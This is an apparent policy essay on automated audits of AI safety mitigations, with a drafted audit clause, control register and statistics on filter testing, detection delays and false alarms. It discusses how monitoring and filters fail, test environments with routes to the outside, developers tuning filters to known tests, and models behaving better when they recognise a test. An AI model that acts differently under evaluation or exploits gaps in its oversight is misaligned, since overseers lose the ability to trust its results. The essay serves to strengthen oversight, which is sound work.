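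An auditing agent can't check several safeguards by talking to a model. For example, it can't find out who holds a copy of the weights or whether staff receive the alerts. It also can't test a sandbox if it makes up the tools' results itself. A model may appear to reach the internet in a Petri transcript, but the web page is only text that the auditor wrote. Such an audit would have missed both the open connection in Anthropic's cyber tests and the shared server in OpenAI's.

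Meridian Labs warns that providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, so outside auditors need protected accounts. Auditors who also have the filter's logs can look up any request that produced a dangerous answer. If the log has no entry for the request, the filter is missing from the surface the auditor tested, and an engineer has to connect it. If the filter read the request and let it through, the developer needs a better filter.

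## A worked draft of the requirement

The regimes described so far each contain part of an automated periodic audit, and none contains all of it. This is how they compare in December 2026:

| Regime | Who checks | How often | On what evidence | Consequence of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Adherence every 12 months; model reports every six months, with exceptions | The developer's choice | A repair plan; fines are possible under the AI Act |
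| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | An outside reviewer | About once a year | Whether staff followed procedures | Disclosure, generally in the next Risk Report |
| White House accord | An internal team and an outside auditor | Not specified | Not specified | No penalty |
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Framework review once a year | Not specified | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent auditor | Once a year from 2028 | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | Published findings; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
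| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Outside auditors, partly through software | Continuously, after major events, and once or twice a year | Depends on the level of assurance | The audit conclusion lapses |
| FedRAMP 20x, Class C | The provider's software and an independent assessor | Every three days for machines; once a year for the assessor | Test results and the technology itself | Repair within recommended times; possible loss of certification |

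The AI laws carry penalties but include few details about evidence. FedRAMP has precise rules on evidence, but it can enforce them because the government is the customer. A requirement for AI developers could take its tests from FedRAMP, its provision for an outside auditor from Illinois law, and its rule on lapsed conclusions from Brundage and colleagues.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause illustrates what a code of practice could contain. No regulator or company has proposed it. "Regulator" means the public body that supervises the developer.

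1. Scope. This clause covers every mitigation that the developer describes in its safety framework or model reports, or relies on when it tests a model with reduced safeguards. It applies on all surfaces, including internal use and contractors' platforms, from the start of the large pre-training run until the developer securely deletes the weights or makes them public.
2. Control register. Each entry gives the claim, the document it comes from, the surface, the test, the threshold, the interval and the owner. The developer builds the list of surfaces from its records of every program that can send requests to the model.
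3. Trigger points. The developer repeats the affected tests before it releases a model version, opens a surface, or changes a mitigation, tool or routing rule. It also repeats them each time effective training compute doubles, and within two days of learning of a serious incident or near miss involving its own model or a similar one.
4. Maximum intervals. The interval is one day for settings, access lists, network isolation and the presence of each filter; seven days for the effectiveness of filters and refusal training; and three months for staff procedures.
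5. Unannounced timing. Software picks a random time for each test within the interval. The teams that operate the mitigations do not learn the time or the test requests in advance. At least a quarter of the requests in each effectiveness test are new.
6. Tamper-evident records. Software writes every result, including errors and repeated tests, to a store outside the tested environment. Neither the operating teams nor any AI model can alter the store unnoticed. The developer keeps the results while the model is in use and for five years afterwards.
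7. Outside re-testing. At least once a year, an independent auditor repeats a sample of the tests from ordinary accounts and re-tests every control that has failed since the last audit. The auditor also switches off some controls under supervision to see whether the software notices, and looks for surfaces missing from the register. The auditor may speak privately to any employee or contractor.
8. Discrepancies. The developer contains and repairs each discrepancy within the time set for its class. A test that does not run counts as a failure of the control it covers.
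9. Reporting. The developer reports each class 1 discrepancy to the regulator within 72 hours. Every three months it sends the regulator all results, with at least five randomly chosen requests and answers from each effectiveness test. It publishes the auditor's report within 30 days and justifies any redactions.
10. Lapse. A claim in the model report lapses when a test confirms a class 1 discrepancy, when the developer misses a test or a repair deadline, when a material change occurs, or 12 months after an auditor last confirmed the claim. The developer marks it as unverified within five business days. A new passing test restores the claim, but after 12 months only an auditor can do so.

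The classes for paragraph 8 are:

| Class | Discrepancy | Contain within | Repair within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mitigation is missing on a surface, or an isolated test environment has a route to the outside | 12 hours, or 30 minutes if a test is running | 7 days |
| 2 | A mitigation runs but misses its threshold | 2 days | 16 days |
| 3 | The mitigation works, but a document describes it wrongly | Not needed | 5 business days |

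To contain a missing filter, the developer might close the affected surface or send its traffic through another one. The separate deadlines follow FedRAMP, which distinguishes reducing a risk from removing its cause. FedRAMP's shortest deadline is twelve hours for its strictest class of service and two days for Class C. The 30-minute limit comes from OpenAI's new rule on severe alerts. The other repair times are judgements, and no study shows that they are right.

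The draft differs from FedRAMP in two ways. The type of failure determines the class, so a developer can't gain time by rating a fault as minor. The deadline also runs from the failed test, whereas FedRAMP's runs from the provider's evaluation of the fault, which the provider could delay.

Most of the elements have a precedent:

| Element | Where it comes from | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|
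| Scope | The EU Code covers a model's whole life; the White House accord covers training as well as deployment | Contractors' platforms and test environments by name |
| Control register | Third-party compliance reviews use lists of controls; FedRAMP asks for automatic inventories | One entry for each surface |
| Trigger points | The EU Code and METR's example framework | Changes to a mitigation |
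| Maximum intervals | FedRAMP 20x, and Brundage and colleagues' principle that faster-changing things need more frequent checks | Daily checks of settings |
| Unannounced timing | Unannounced inspections at Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance level | Random times for routine tests |
| Tamper-evident records | The same assurance level; Illinois sets how long to keep audit reports | The same period for every test result |
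| Outside re-testing | The Illinois audit, and FedRAMP's checks that a measure both exists and works | A search for unlisted surfaces |
| Repair deadlines | FedRAMP | Classes fixed in advance |
| Reporting | Illinois for the 72-hour and 30-day limits; the EU Code for the five samples | Results every three months |
| Lapse | Brundage and colleagues | A public mark on the lapsed claim |

The five samples let a regulator judge a test without repeating it. The European Commission's Code requires them in model reports for each relevant evaluation, so that readers can interpret the results independently. Five samples are enough to show whether the "dangerous requests" were realistic attacks or textbook questions, but too few to measure a filter's block rate.

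### The control register

Suppose a developer offers a model on 20 surfaces and claims that its biology filter blocks at least 95 per cent of dangerous requests on all of them. Part of its control register might look like this:

| Claim | Surface | Test | Passes if | Interval | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter reads all traffic | Each of the 20 | Send four dangerous requests | The filter flags at least one | 1 day | Platform team |
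| The blocking threshold is 0.50 | Each of the 20 | Read the live setting | It is 0.50 | 1 day | Safeguards team |
| The filter blocks at least 95% | All 20 together | Send 400 dangerous requests, 20 to each surface | It misses fewer than 29 | 7 days | Safeguards team |
| Test environments are isolated | Hacking tests | Try to reach an outside address directly and through shared services | Every attempt fails | 1 day, and before each test | Evaluation team |
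| Staff answer severe alerts within 30 minutes | Internal monitoring | Compare alert and response times | All are within 30 minutes | 3 months | Security team |

The full register would also name the source document for each claim.

A complete register also shows where the weak points are, because it lists every surface, the settings that protect it and the tests it recently failed. An outsider can already find a missing filter on a public surface by sending a few requests, so a stolen register would reveal most about internal surfaces.

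The developer can reduce this risk by storing the sensitive parts separately. The public needs to know how many controls passed and which claims have lapsed. The regulator also needs the register and the results. Only the auditor and the staff who run the audit software need the full set of test requests, especially the ones that got past the filter. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill (the version one chamber passed) lets developers restrict copying and exempts auditors' working papers and unredacted reports held by the state from public records requests.

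Fast repairs also help, because a stolen list of missing filters is of little use to a thief if the developer contains each gap within 12 hours. The register's thresholds and the record of successful attacks stay useful for longer.

An audit can create a security vulnerability. FedRAMP advises providers not to weaken a system's security to make it easier to scan. If a developer promises never to suspend the auditor's accounts, an attacker who steals one can keep sending dangerous requests. Requests from those accounts should therefore pass through the same filters as everyone else's, and the accounts should expire after a set number of requests.

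### How many test requests a filter needs

A miss is a test request that the filter fails to flag, whatever the model then answers. If the filter misses a share m of dangerous requests, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of exactly k misses in 400 is:

P(k) = 400! ÷ (k! × (400 − k)!) × mᵏ × (1 − m)⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

A filter that blocks exactly 95 per cent misses 20 of the 400 on average. Some tests will have more by chance, and an alarm at 21 misses would go off in 44 per cent of tests with nothing wrong. The register therefore sets the alarm at 29. Adding up P(k) from 29 to 400 gives the chance of an alarm:

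| State of the filter | How the software spreads the requests | Expected misses | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 95% everywhere | Any way | 20 | 3.1% |
| Blocks 90% everywhere | Any way | 40 | 97.7% |
| Absent on one surface with 2% of traffic | In proportion to traffic | 27.6 | 41.9% |
| Absent on one surface with 2% of traffic | 20 to each surface | 39 | 99.7% |

The third row is the dangerous one because the overall miss rate does not show that the filter misses every request on the unprotected surface. About eight of the 400 requests reach that surface, and their misses are counted together with the ordinary ones. The overall miss rate is therefore 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 100% = 6.9%, which is not far above the permitted 5%.

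Reporting the results by surface would reveal the eight misses. But a sample in proportion to traffic has a 67 per cent chance of containing no requests to a smaller surface with 0.1 per cent of traffic. Sending 20 requests to each surface solves both problems with the same total of 400. If a surface has no filter, all 20 of its requests will be missed, which would almost never happen with a working filter.

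A daily check that the filter is present needs far fewer requests. A working filter misses four independent requests in a row about once in 160,000 attempts, so daily checks across 20 surfaces would produce one false alarm in about 22 years. The four requests should differ from one another, because a filter that misses one wording may also miss a similar one.

Twenty requests per surface are too few to detect a filter that has merely weakened on one surface. A separate alarm for six or more misses on any surface would go off falsely in about 0.7 per cent of weekly rounds, but if the filter's block rate fell to 90 per cent on a single surface, the alarm would go off only 1.1 per cent of the time. Testing each surface as thoroughly as the filter overall would take 8,000 requests a week.

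Using the daily comparison of settings takes less work than testing each surface separately. If all 20 surfaces run the same filter version with the same threshold, a result from all of them together should apply to each. FedRAMP allows this kind of sampling for effectively identical resources, unless it makes detection less efficient or effective. The combined result may still not apply to every surface, for example if a partner's software changes the text of requests before they reach the filter.

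All these figures are calculated as if the test requests were a random sample of dangerous requests, but nobody has such a sample. A block rate of 95 per cent therefore applies only to the kinds of request in the test set.

### How long a fault lasts before a check finds it

The delay before a check finds a fault depends on the interval between checks, T, and the probability that a single check detects the fault, d. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any time, the next check comes after T/2 on average. It takes 1/d checks on average to find the fault, and each check after the first adds T:

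mean delay = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

The next table applies the formula to the missing filter on the surface with 2 per cent of traffic. It assumes 1,000 dangerous requests a day across all surfaces, so 20 reach this surface, and a working filter would have blocked 19.

| Check | T | d | Mean delay | Extra requests past the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect yearly audit | 365 days | 1 | 183 days | About 3,470 |
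| Weekly test, in proportion to traffic | 7 days | 0.42 | 13 days | About 250 |
| Weekly test, 20 requests per surface | 7 days | 1 | 3.5 days | About 70 |
| Daily test, four requests per surface | 1 day | 1 | Half a day | About 10 |

On average, the weekly test finds the fault about 14 times sooner than a perfect yearly audit, even though it usually misses it. This is the main argument for frequent automated checks. The delay can still be long, because there is an 11 per cent chance that four weekly tests in a row miss the fault.

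The formula also assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the fault. A program that sends the same 400 requests every week may miss the same fault every week. For a surface that nobody has listed, d is zero and the fault lasts until someone finds it another way, as one did for eleven months on Anthropic's feedback platforms. A developer choosing between hourly checks and a better list of surfaces should improve the list.

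Exposure continues after detection until the developer contains the problem. Under the draft, a missing filter goes undetected for half a day on average with daily tests, and the developer then has up to 12 hours to contain it. Testing hourly would save less than half a day on average, so a faster response soon matters as much as more frequent tests.

### False alarms across many controls

A false alarm rate of 3.1 per cent seems low for one filter, but a large developer might test a hundred controls by sampling. If each has the same false alarm rate a and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among n controls is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

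| Controls tested every week | Chance of a false alarm in a given week | False alarms per year | False alarms per year if a second test must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 46.4% | 32 | 1 |
| 100 | 95.6% | 160 | 5 |

Staff who face three false alarms a week may start to dismiss real ones, as reviewers did with some warnings in Anthropic's training environments. The developer could raise the threshold for each alarm to 35 misses. A sound filter would then trigger it only 0.11 per cent of the time, but the test would have only an 82 per cent chance of catching a fall to 90 per cent.

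Repeating a failed test with 400 fresh requests works better. Two false alarms in a row occur about 0.09 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of the time both tests catch a fall to 90 per cent. The rule must allow only one repeat, because a developer that could keep repeating the test would eventually pass with a bad filter. The software should run the repeat within hours, and the repair deadline should still count from the first failure.

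Only tests based on samples need this treatment. If the live threshold is 0.60 and the register says 0.50, a second reading adds little.

A trial period would help developers set sensible thresholds. Levi and colleagues suggest that companies run a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins. A few months of automated checks without penalties would similarly show which tests raise false alarms.

### Developers who tune to the tests

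A developer that knows what is in the test can improve its score without making the model safer. Suppose a weekly test reuses 300 old requests and adds 100 new ones. The developer has trained its filter on the old requests, so the filter blocks all 300 of those but only 80 of the new ones. It therefore blocks 380 of the 400, the same result expected from a filter that blocks 95 per cent of old and new requests alike.

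Scoring the new requests separately exposes the problem. A filter that really blocked 95 per cent of requests would miss 20 or more out of 100 new ones only about once in ten million tests. Paragraph 5 therefore requires a quarter of the requests to be new. An outside auditor should write at least some of them, since the developer could otherwise write easy ones.

Tuning the filter to the test set protects users if the set contains attacks that people actually use. The harm comes when the developer presents success on familiar attacks as evidence about unfamiliar ones. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible but also protected against gaming, and these two principles are in tension here. A developer can satisfy both by publishing the method and scoring rules in advance while the auditor keeps the requests secret until running them.

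Random timing prevents the simpler trick of tightening the filter shortly before a scheduled test and relaxing it afterwards. It also catches accidental faults that follow a pattern. If a maintenance job switches the filter off every Sunday, Monday checks will never detect the fault. A weekly check at a random time has a one in seven chance of falling on a Sunday, so by the formula above it finds the fault after about 45 days on average. Daily checks at random times would find it sooner because they would include every Sunday.

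Keeping the test requests secret can't fully prevent a model from behaving better when it recognises a test, but this problem affects filters and network settings less than it affects refusals.

The yearly outside audit must look for what the developer's own tests leave out, so the auditor must be able to talk to staff. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a programme for outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and reports that they can receive source code, monitoring systems and technical documentation as each evaluation requires.

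Their access to people is narrower. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

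Under these limits, an engineer who knew about an unlisted surface might never have a chance to mention it privately. The draft therefore allows private conversations with anyone, including contractors. Contractors used Anthropic's unfiltered feedback platforms, but according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before the law passed.

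Suitable auditors may also be hard to find at first. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

### Failed tests as legal evidence

Company lawyers may object that the clause makes a developer produce evidence against itself. The objection is serious because a failed test can undermine a good-faith defence, and a company that fears lawsuits may write fewer or vaguer claims.

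State AI laws expose developers to less liability than they might fear. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the Illinois and New York laws expressly bar private lawsuits, leaving enforcement to the attorneys general. In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, but the law, SB 53, does not bar private lawsuits as explicitly, and it lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation. Lawmakers cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before passing it.

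But other laws still apply, as in California's suit against OpenAI. ITPro reports that the attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A detailed record of failed tests would give such a plaintiff more evidence.

The European Commission's Code partly answers this by recognising that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That statement doesn't protect a company that broke the law, and it covers serious incidents, not failed tests. The Code also warns that relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so companies need to keep records beforehand.

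The draft could go further with an eleventh paragraph:

11. Prompt repair. The regulator does not seek a penalty for a discrepancy that the developer's own checks found and that the developer contained, repaired and reported on time. This protection does not cover altered or missing records, a claim that the developer repeated after it lapsed, or a control that has failed three times in 12 months.

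Without the limit of three failures, a developer could keep breaking the same control and repairing it without consequences. The paragraph would bind only the regulator that enforces the code. Protecting a developer from other authorities or private plaintiffs would take legislation, and lawmakers would have good reason not to protect the developer from claims by people its model had harmed.

The lapse rule reduces the legal risk too. Under SB 53's good-faith exception, a developer that marks a claim as unverified soon after a failure is in a much better position than one that leaves the claim in its model report.

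### What a pass leaves open

A filter that passes every test with a block rate of 95 per cent still lets through 50 of every 1,000 dangerous requests. If each wording of a request has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 wordings has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The audit would correctly confirm the developer's claim, but a reader who took "passed" to mean "safe" would be misled.

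The tests can also become outdated. Krywko reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A long run of passes may mean only that attackers now use techniques the tests don't cover. A board that sees passes every week may also become less willing to pay for the open-ended attacks that would find those techniques.

The reporting rules can limit this false confidence. Each result should state the claim tested, the date, and the surfaces and kinds of request covered. A count such as "99 of 100 controls passed" can mislead, because the one that failed might be the control that keeps a model inside the environment for a hacking test. Like the assessors in FedRAMP's second pilot, an AI auditor should avoid a single overall verdict. The audit report should also list the claims in the model report that nobody could test, so that readers don't assume they passed.

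Unlisted surfaces are harder to report on, but an auditor can estimate how many there are with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the register lists 20 surfaces. The auditor searches independently, using network traffic, invoices and interviews, and finds ten surfaces, nine of which are in the register. This suggests that the register contains about 90 per cent of all surfaces, so the true total is about 20 × 10 ÷ 9, or 22. The auditor has already found one of the two missing surfaces, so perhaps one more remains. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. It is also probably too low, because surfaces that are hard for the developer to notice are often hard for the auditor too.
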